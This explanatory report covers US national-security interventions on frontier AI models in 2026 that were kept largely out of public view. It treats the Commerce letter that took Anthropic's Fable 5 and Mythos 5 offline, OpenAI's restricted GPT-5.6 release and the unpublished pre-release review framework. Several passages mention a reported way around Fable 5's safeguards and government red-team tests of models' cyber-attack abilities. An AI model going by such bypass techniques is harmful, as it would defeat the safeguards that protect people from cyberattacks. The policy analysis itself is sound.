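# Regulating AI models for national security without public disclosure

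## What does it mean to regulate an AI model without public disclosure?

A government regulates an AI model without public disclosure when it restricts, delays or tests the model, usually on grounds of national security, and the public cannot read the order, the rule behind it or the reasons for it. An official might send the developer a letter, call a meeting, or test the model under an agreement that neither side publishes. These actions apply to one model at a time, whereas governments usually regulate a product by publishing a rule that applies to everyone who sells it.

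A model-level intervention is a government measure that targets the release, users, safeguards or testing of a particular AI model or class of models. A limit on chip sales also affects AI, but it leaves developers to decide what to do with any given model. The interventions of 2026 concerned frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. That June, a private letter from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to take two models offline. By early August, the White House had completed a framework under Executive Order 14409 for reviewing models before release, but declined to publish it.

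### Weights, servers and downloads

A trained AI model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how to calculate with them, make up a working system. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Customers send text to the server and get text back, but they don't receive the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

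Stopping the use of a model is fairly easy when it runs on one company's servers. The company can cut users off within hours, block certain requests or check who its customers are. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the June letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the same day that it was disabling both models. The letter concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so everyone lost access. These controls don't work on downloaded weights, because copies sit on machines the developer doesn't know about and a skilled user can train the safeguards away, so the last useful time to intervene on an open-weight model is before it is published.

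Open-weight models also limit how long a control on a provider's servers matters. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks. The gap was smaller in later tests, but AISI cautioned that those tests did not predict whether open-weight models would match the most recent frontier jumps.

Those jumps made the question practical in 2026, when models began to find and exploit software flaws unaided. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's new model could do so in every major operating system and web browser, and AISI saw the same model complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that by December 1, two OpenAI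 models with their cyber safeguards disabled had broken into a better-protected network in every completed run. It also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose release US officials had asked OpenAI in June to limit, failed every time.

### Who intervenes, and how

Four US bodies matter most here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models, often before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.

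The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass the threshold set under Executive Order 14409. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST.

The lightest intervention is testing models before release. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (AI Law Wiki, 2026). NIST already had such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

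A government can also seek to delay a model's release or limit who may use it, and the two often go together. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened the model to around 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives July 9 as the date of the public launch, which came after CAISI had done more testing.

A government may also demand changes to a model's safeguards. Before Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens the main model's inputs and outputs, to block the bypass technique that had worried officials. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The company says it worked closely with the government but doesn't say who proposed the classifier.

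The strictest form is a licence requirement, which makes an activity unlawful until an agency permits it. BIS can impose one by publishing a rule or by sending an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The government does not make these letters public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, and Commerce has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to China. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the June control on Anthropic was also a licence requirement, and Commerce dropped it after the company agreed to security commitments.

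### Orders, and requests that are hard to refuse

A company can be penalized for refusing an order. Breaking an export control, for example, can bring fines and, if the breach is wilful, prison. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June letter but complied with it. A request carries no stated penalty, so a company may in principle decline it and launch its product.

When OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June, it was formally granting a government request. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and a second White House office, according to the single unnamed source behind Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also attributes the limited preview to a government request. But OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants' names with the government, while Axios reported that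 the government had approved them. If the government did approve the participants, the arrangement was much closer to licensing than if OpenAI shared their names as a courtesy.

When reporters wrote in July that OpenAI had received approval for the full launch, Axios quoted a White House official as objecting that "No such permission is required or granted". Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supports the official's legal claim, because nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a regime without statutory authority.

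Critics answer that the legal form hardly matters. On the day of the limited preview, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect set up an involuntary preapproval regime, and cited the Anthropic and OpenAI cases as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls the later framework "voluntary" in name only. The two cases fall short of proof because the argument relies on OpenAI having received its request within two weeks of a rival losing two models because of a letter. But OpenAI's own explanation supports the argument. The company said that it did not want this kind of process to become the default, and that it was going along because this was the strongest path to broader availability. A company that reasons this way expects to be worse off if it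 refuses, even if no official has said what would happen.

### Four layers of secrecy

A government can keep secret that a measure of this kind exists, whom it targets, what the rule or threshold is, and the reasons and evidence behind it. It can keep each of these secret without the others.

How well a government can hide the existence of a measure depends a great deal on the model. Fable 5, one of the two models in the June letter, had so many users that its disappearance needed explaining within hours. If a company hasn't yet released a model, officials can ask for a delay and outsiders may never suspect that they did. Scholars of secrecy call this a deep secret, unlike a shallow one, where people know that someone is withholding something.

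When the target is secret, people know about a measure but not which company or model it concerns. The rule itself can also be secret. The government has not published its threshold for covered frontier models. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes the definition of its "Critical" cyber threshold, which a model reaches if, for example, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

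The government can withhold its reasons and evidence even from the company it is regulating. Anthropic wrote that the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the company had to work out for itself which reported bypass had prompted it. Test results can also be kept from the public. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites unnamed Wall Street Journal sources who say officials have told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews.

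A government can disclose some parts of a measure and keep others secret. Suppose a minister tells parliament that the government has ordered one developer to hold back one model. The minister also publishes the rule, which bars companies from releasing any model that breaks into a certain test network, without human help, in more than half of its attempts. The minister does not name the developer, a firm called Larkfield, or release the test network or the scores. The public knows that the measure exists and what the rule is, but not who the target is or what the evidence shows. A week later, Larkfield cancels a launch event, and a newspaper infers that it is the developer and reports this. The target is now public even though the government did not disclose it, but outsiders still cannot check whether the model exceeded the limit.

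If the minister instead named Larkfield and published its scores but kept the pass mark secret, Larkfield's customers would know roughly what happened. Its rivals would be worse off than before, because they could not tell whether their own models would be next. Who is disadvantaged therefore depends on which layer a government hides.

The American framework is also partly public and partly secret. The White House has confirmed that it exists, but has not disclosed the covered companies, the evaluation criteria, the reasoning behind outcomes or the "trusted partners" (organisations chosen to receive a model before general release), according to the Cato Institute (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who say that participating companies are allowed to see the framework, so it is closed only to those who do not take part.

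### Classified, withheld and commercially confidential

Information can be out of public reach for quite different reasons, and the reason determines who could release it.

Information is classified when an authorised official marks it as secret under national security rules. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and leaking it can be a crime. Executive Order 14409 calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber capabilities of models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) also describes the threshold as classified, but the order uses the word only for the process.

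Withheld information is unclassified information that an agency keeps from the public by choice or under a legal exemption. The order does not designate the framework as classified, and policymakers had expected to see details. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" such things to everyone. The White House could reverse that decision at any time without declassifying anything.

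Commercially confidential information belongs in substance to a company. A developer that submits a model for testing may reveal its architecture, its training data or its launch plans, and the government's duty of silence protects the developer from competitors. Under the order, government access to covered models comes with confidentiality, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. The company can usually waive this protection and publish its own material, which it cannot do with a classified finding about its model. ("Confidential" is also the name of the lowest grade of classified information in the United States. The two uses have nothing to do with each other.)

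A single test report might well contain a classified attack method, an official's unclassified opinion that the agency prefers not to share, and a page on how the company built the model.

The distinction matters under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal records. An agency must release the records requested unless an exemption applies, and the requester can sue if it refuses. Properly classified records are exempt, as are trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Wanting to keep a record private is not enough, so an agency that withholds an unclassified record needs another exemption, such as the one for internal deliberations, and may have to defend its decision in court.

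Informal regulation can fall outside FOIA, which does not cover the President's closest advisers and yields only records that exist. If an official phones a company and asks it to wait two weeks, there may be no record to request. Even the June letter, a formal order, rested on evidence that, by Anthropic's account, the government had at first given the company only verbally.

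## How did a private letter take two AI models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an is-informed letter saying the company now needed a licence before it could let any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Such letters had until then been used mostly to restrict chip sales to China. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Mythos 5 came back for some American institutions after two weeks, and Fable 5 for the public on July 1.

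### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls on civilian goods usually rest on published rules. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and an exporter checks its product, the destination and the buyer against the rules to see whether it needs a licence. But no list covers everything, since a company may design a chip just below a listed limit, or a harmless-looking machine may be going to a missile factory. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, therefore provide for is-informed letters, which can require a licence for exports that would otherwise not need one.

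BIS must first find an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for, or divert it to, a purpose listed in the regulations. These purposes include nuclear weapons, missiles and the work of military intelligence services in certain countries. Because the finding is about risk, officials don't have to show that anyone has diverted anything or that the company has done anything wrong. A senior BIS official then gives the notice or directs someone else to give it. The notice may be given by phone, with a written version following within two working days. In Anthropic's case, the Secretary signed the letter himself.

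The requirement binds the company as soon as it receives the notice. From then on, a wilful export without a licence is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. The company can apply for a licence, but it has to stop exporting while it waits.

BIS may notify a company individually or publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Private notice is useful when the concern is one suspicious buyer, since a published notice would warn that buyer. According to Just Security, these letters often come before broader, public restrictions, so BIS can stop a trade while it is still writing the rule. Companies that receive a letter have generally been free to talk about it.

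By contrast, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a published rule on chips in foreign data centres. It took effect on November 19, the day of publication, and the public has 60 days to comment. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it sets a numerical threshold for the computing power that a data centre may provide to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries before the chips need a licence. Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days to get one. Anthropic got neither a numerical threshold nor a grace period. This rule bound companies as immediately as a letter does, so speed can't be the whole reason for sending a letter. A letter also spares officials from having to write criteria that would apply to everyone.

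### Chip companies told their investors

Nvidia received one of these notices on August 26, 2022. Citing the risk of military use, the government told the company that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips, then the leading processors for training AI models, to China or Russia. The requirement put in doubt about $400 million of possible sales to China that Nvidia had included in a forecast published two days before the notice. The company disclosed the requirement on August 31 in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. In October, BIS published a rule imposing similar limits on the whole industry.

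In April 2025 the government did the same with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the published limits. It informed Nvidia on April 9, and in an April 15 filing the company warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The following month BIS wrote to the main makers of chip design software. Synopsys, one of those companies, received its letter on May 29, announced it the same day, and suspended its financial forecasts. BIS rescinded the software letters on July 2, and the companies announced this too.

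Investors learned of these notices within a week because a listed company that doesn't disclose a loss of this size risks being sued by its shareholders. The filings gave the products, the countries and the broad reason, but not the evidence. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had no public shareholders in June 2026. Its letter came to light because a product that, by the company's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people disappeared. A privately held company with an unreleased model would have no public shareholders to inform, and no users would notice if the model were withdrawn.

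### From the first letter to the withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with filters that blocked most cybersecurity work, and Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive use. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had taken part in testing Fable 5 and had approved its launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald).

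Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the officials gave no details on the first call and asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The letter followed that afternoon.

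According to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide" or providing them to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement also covered deemed exports, meaning releases of controlled technology to foreign people inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on staff could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem.

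Reuters had seen a copy of the letter by June 15, and Bloomberg published it on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. For the first few days, specialists had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's early analysis pointed to Commerce's power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction, but Lutnick had cited foreign military intelligence.

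On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 institutions, including government agencies. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, so a cabinet member was now deciding by name who could use a commercial product.

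Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and announced the decision on X, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The terms were in another letter, which Reuters saw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

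In its own, longer list, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, staff to work beside them, computing power for their research and an advance look at its threat reports. It described the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so readers can't tell which promises Commerce had required. The condition about future models is the most important, because the June 12 letter had covered only two named products. Eighteen days later, the government had given up control of those products and had a commitment about later models.

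### Two accounts of the reasons

In his first letter, Lutnick cited as his legal ground the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Officials provided details later, mostly anonymously.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave his account publicly. As Rozenshtein relates it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. They also complained that Anthropic had dismissed their first calls and told them Amodei was at a wellness retreat. By these accounts, the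 government imposed the export control as a last resort because Anthropic would not cooperate.

People close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this to Fox Business. They said that there was no retreat, that the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that nobody refused to fix anything. Anthropic's technical account is easier to check. It wrote on June 12 that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added on June 30 that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail its first statement had left out. But when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

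The technical dispute is about whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not already get from other models. Anthropic has described tests of this, while the government has offered only characterisations. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the Secretary had treated as inadequate.

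Those two judgements can be reconciled. Anthropic itself describes the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. If a method gets past the filters on a harmless task, officials can't rule out that a variation will work on a harmful one, and they would rather find out while the model is offline. This is the best argument for what Commerce did. But it applies to every model with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control the others.

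Some people suspected a political motive because the government had singled out Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June letter, and Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether it was based on objective security concerns. The evidence for a political motive is circumstantial, but the administration lifted the control in under three weeks, and in the same month it sought limits on a model from Anthropic's main rival.

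### OpenAI's limited release

That rival was OpenAI, which began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, with no public order behind it. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. According to the same report, the administration believed a slower release would give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

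OpenAI did not place the model in its highest risk category. In its tests, the flagship version of GPT-5.6 found bugs in the browser projects Chromium and Firefox, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself. So the government was asking for restraint at a lower level of risk than the one OpenAI's published policy defines as critical.

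An outsider who wanted to challenge the two interventions would have had much more to dispute in Anthropic's case, because Lutnick's letter cited its legal authorities. A business that couldn't get GPT-5.6 in late June had no order to challenge in court.

### Do the two legal grounds fit?

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, in the EAR at 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user". A military-intelligence end user is, roughly, an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation in the armed forces of a listed country, such as China, Russia or Venezuela.

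An obvious objection to the letter is that it applied to every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use this provision for such a broad licence requirement. The regulation refers to specific exports, yet the letter covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Chinese intelligence officer. Commerce could reply that the test includes diversion. A ban limited to the listed countries would be easy to evade, because anyone can open an account from anywhere and an intelligence service would probably hide its identity. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the finding some factual basis. The risk of diversion justifies going beyond China and Russia, but it doesn't explain why nationality should be the dividing line, since an intelligence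 service that can recruit a Canadian to open an account can also recruit an American.

The second power comes from section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. The section requires the executive branch to identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security, through an interagency process that includes public notice and comment. Commerce must then control those technologies. Commerce had already cited the section for published rules, including one in August 2022 on chip materials and design software, although an export control expert told Reuters that it had never used the power before. The new step was using the section through a private letter.

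Critics question whether anyone ever identified Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an emerging technology. Commerce's best answer is that the section expressly allows interim controls and gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required. That power would be of little use if officials had to finish a public consultation first. Commerce could also point out that its 2018 request for public comments listed artificial intelligence as a possible emerging technology. But the text allows interim controls on technology that the process has identified, and asking the public about artificial intelligence in general is much less specific than identifying a type of model. The critics have the stronger argument on this ground, but they would still have to defeat the first ground, because Commerce needs only one of the two.

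Another question is what exactly Commerce was controlling. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown observes that the letter never identifies that item. Commerce might answer that a model is also software, and that section 744.22 covers any item under the EAR, including unlisted items.

### Does answering a prompt export a model?

Most of the legal commentary concentrates on whether giving users access to a model counts as an export. Few lawyers would doubt that Anthropic had exported something if it had sent its model's weights to a foreign company, but a user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers.

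Under the EAR, a deemed export needs a "release" of technology or source code, which happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or receives the technology in an exchange. According to Harvard Law Review's essay, BIS explained in 2016 that neither seeing an item briefly nor having potential access to it is necessarily a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the code, so use of the model is hard to classify as a release. Use from abroad is hard to classify as an export for a similar reason, since Anthropic sends those users answers and keeps the model.

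Commerce could reply that each answer transfers a little of the model's ability. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories have copied its models' abilities this way. If enough prompts can transfer most of what makes a model valuable, a rule that covers only the weights misses the main way the technology leaves the country.

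The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and computers run in a translated form called object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, yet the EAR exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If laborious reconstruction doesn't count as a release for ordinary software, it is hard to see why it should for AI models. Distillation also takes a great many queries, so it would be a good reason to limit bulk use but not to stop an individual from asking a single question.

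Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead argue that a model's answer is itself technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, such as certain tools for cyberattacks. Anthropic plainly sends the answer to the user, so the problem about release disappears. This seems to be Commerce's strongest theory, but it covers only the dangerous answers. A ban on all answers then makes sense only as a precaution, assuming that Anthropic's filters can't block the dangerous ones. The two sides disagree about whether they can. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter targeted the models and never mentioned particular outputs.

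BIS's own advisory opinions also count against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on these opinions for years and that the opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. Commerce could reply that an advisory opinion addresses one company's question about particular facts, and that an agency may change its position. None of the three opinions dealt with a service that could write attack code on request.

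In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks that power. Their reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove a doubt, and one chamber's view in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's public November rule on data centres also suggests that it lacks the power. The rule dealt with remote access to chips, but it required a licence for shipping the chips, not for the customer's remote use of them. BIS would not have needed to write the rule that way if it believed that remote use was already an export.

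Another objection rests on an exception for published material. Section 734.7 excludes software and technology from the EAR once they are available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, such as by open subscription. Anyone could subscribe to Fable 5, though Mythos 5 wasn't open to the public. Commerce can reasonably reply that Anthropic had published access to a service but never the model itself. But this reply undermines the rest of Commerce's case, because if a subscription doesn't hand over the model under the exception, it is difficult to argue that a prompt hands it over under the control. Commerce could instead argue that users do receive technology, but that restrictions in Anthropic's terms of use keep it from counting as published. It would still have to show that a prompt releases the technology.

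### Could a court have stopped it?

A weak legal argument can be enough if no court can examine it properly. People who sue a federal agency normally rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's actions from that review and from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule.

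The only arguments left to a challenger are that the order violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting speech, or that the agency acted entirely outside its powers, which is very hard to prove. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a claim of the second kind from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on a trade blacklist, because the company had not shown that Commerce had broken a clear and specific command in the statute. By that standard, the dispute over the word "release" probably favours the government, since it concerns how to read an ambiguous term. The lack of notice and comment under section 4817 comes closer to breaking a specific command, but winning on that point would not invalidate the letter as long as section 744.22 stands by itself.

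The government can argue in defense of this arrangement that judges are badly placed to second-guess a forecast about foreign intelligence services, and that a control that waited for a trial would come too late to prevent harm. But the arrangement also lets the government use this new legal theory to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people before anyone outside the executive branch has tested the theory.

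On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a litigation software start-up and Anthropic customer, sued the US government in federal court in Washington over losing access to Fable 5 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion had built its platform on the model and had employees in Canada. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the government from using the act's emergency powers to restrict "informational materials". Commerce could simply answer that Lutnick's letter did not rest on the emergency powers act.

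The court never decided any of this. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says in its notice *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access. If Legion had continued, the government would surely have argued that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could have answered that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the control, and that a measure lasting 18 days will always end before a court can rule on it. Anthropic might have had a stronger claim of its own, but it chose to comply and negotiate.

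### What Congress asked, and what BIS answered

On June 18, before Legion sued, four members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, which are listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Two of the members were Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two were Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. They asked whether Commerce had followed the notice process in section 4817, what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, and whether other models had the same capability, including open-weight models still in use. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the control lifted, who would decide, and whether any other developer had received such a letter. They requested a reply by June 26 and offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary. Most of the questions concerned procedure and standards,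 so the government could have answered them without describing any attack technique.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the June letter had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't require their formal approval. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had made that evaluation, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI.

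Kessler's testimony helps the government under section 744.22, which does not require BIS to consult other departments before it sends a letter. It hurts the government under section 4817, which requires several agencies to take part in identifying an emerging technology, because Kessler's answer makes it less likely that they did. Commerce could impose the licence requirement alone, but four departments would have had a say if Anthropic had applied for a licence to serve a single foreign customer.

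Kessler was also asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under an executive order that is formally voluntary. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. OpenAI may have had to work this out for itself in June, but now an official had said it publicly. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of writing rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, questioned whether the agency should put its resources into enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

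By early December 2026, no later is-informed letter to an AI developer had become public. That is weak evidence that Commerce hasn't sent one, because a letter about an unreleased model could leave no public trace. Developers also get little warning from the published rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, as part of a wider regulation that BIS never enforced. The November rule formally removed that entry, leaving none for model weights. If Commerce decides that a developer's next model needs a licence, the developer may first learn of it from a letter.

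## What is known about the unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful AI models before release. The order is public, but the White House has shown the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31, only to companies. Most of what is known about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended those briefings. They say that it covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private), that officials from several agencies take part in the reviews, and that it does not clearly define its main terms.

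### The order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House's order set a 60-day deadline, which ran out on August 1. It put three departments in charge: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. They had to consult several White House advisers and NIST, so CAISI, which is part of NIST, had only a consulting role.

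Clause (a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how capable AI models are at cyber operations. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that lets testers compare models by score. The clause also calls for a threshold for covered frontier models. The NSA's director sets this threshold after consulting other officials.

Clause (a) of the order applies the word "classified" only to the benchmarking process, and it allows officials to share "such assessments", meaning the test results, "as appropriate". Axios reported that the threshold is classified too, and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing for the framework, has not kept to one reading. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking method, but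 its *Complaint* (2026), filed the same day, refers to "classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds".

The order itself does not classify the threshold. The NSA's director could still classify it under the ordinary rules, and would have a reason to, since the pass mark on a secret test can reveal something about the test. The threshold may well be classified today, but if so, that was a separate decision, which could be reversed without amending the order.

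Clause (b) describes what developers "would be able to" do under the framework. They could ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under agreed conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. They could also work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

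In the order, the 30 days run until the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though much of the press coverage describes them as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer gives officials a model on March 1, gives it to a group of banks and hospitals on March 31, and opens it to the public on April 20, the government has had its full 30 days, but the public launch comes 50 days after officials received the model.

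In May, Axios reported that an earlier draft of the order called for developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. The final order reduced this to at most 30 days, but the period ends when the partners get access rather than at the public launch, which restores some of the lost time.

Clause (c) keeps section 3 from authorising mandatory licensing, but two provisions at the end of the order limit how much this protects a developer. Section 5(a) preserves any authority the law already gives an agency, including BIS's power over exports. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue the government for breaking clause (c).

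Section 3 also gives officials no power to refuse a release when a review goes badly, and it does not require the developer to fix any problems found. If the NSA's testers found on day 29 that a model could break into power stations, the order would not let them stop the launch on day 31. They would have to persuade the developer to stop it or use another law.

### What people at the briefings described

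Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline. On August 4, White House staff went through the document with a larger group. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those present, along with a variety of smaller companies. According to Axios in September, the staff did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, and companies have since relied largely on memory. The people who described it to reporters presumably did too. Their accounts agree on the main points, but several may come from the same few people at that meeting.

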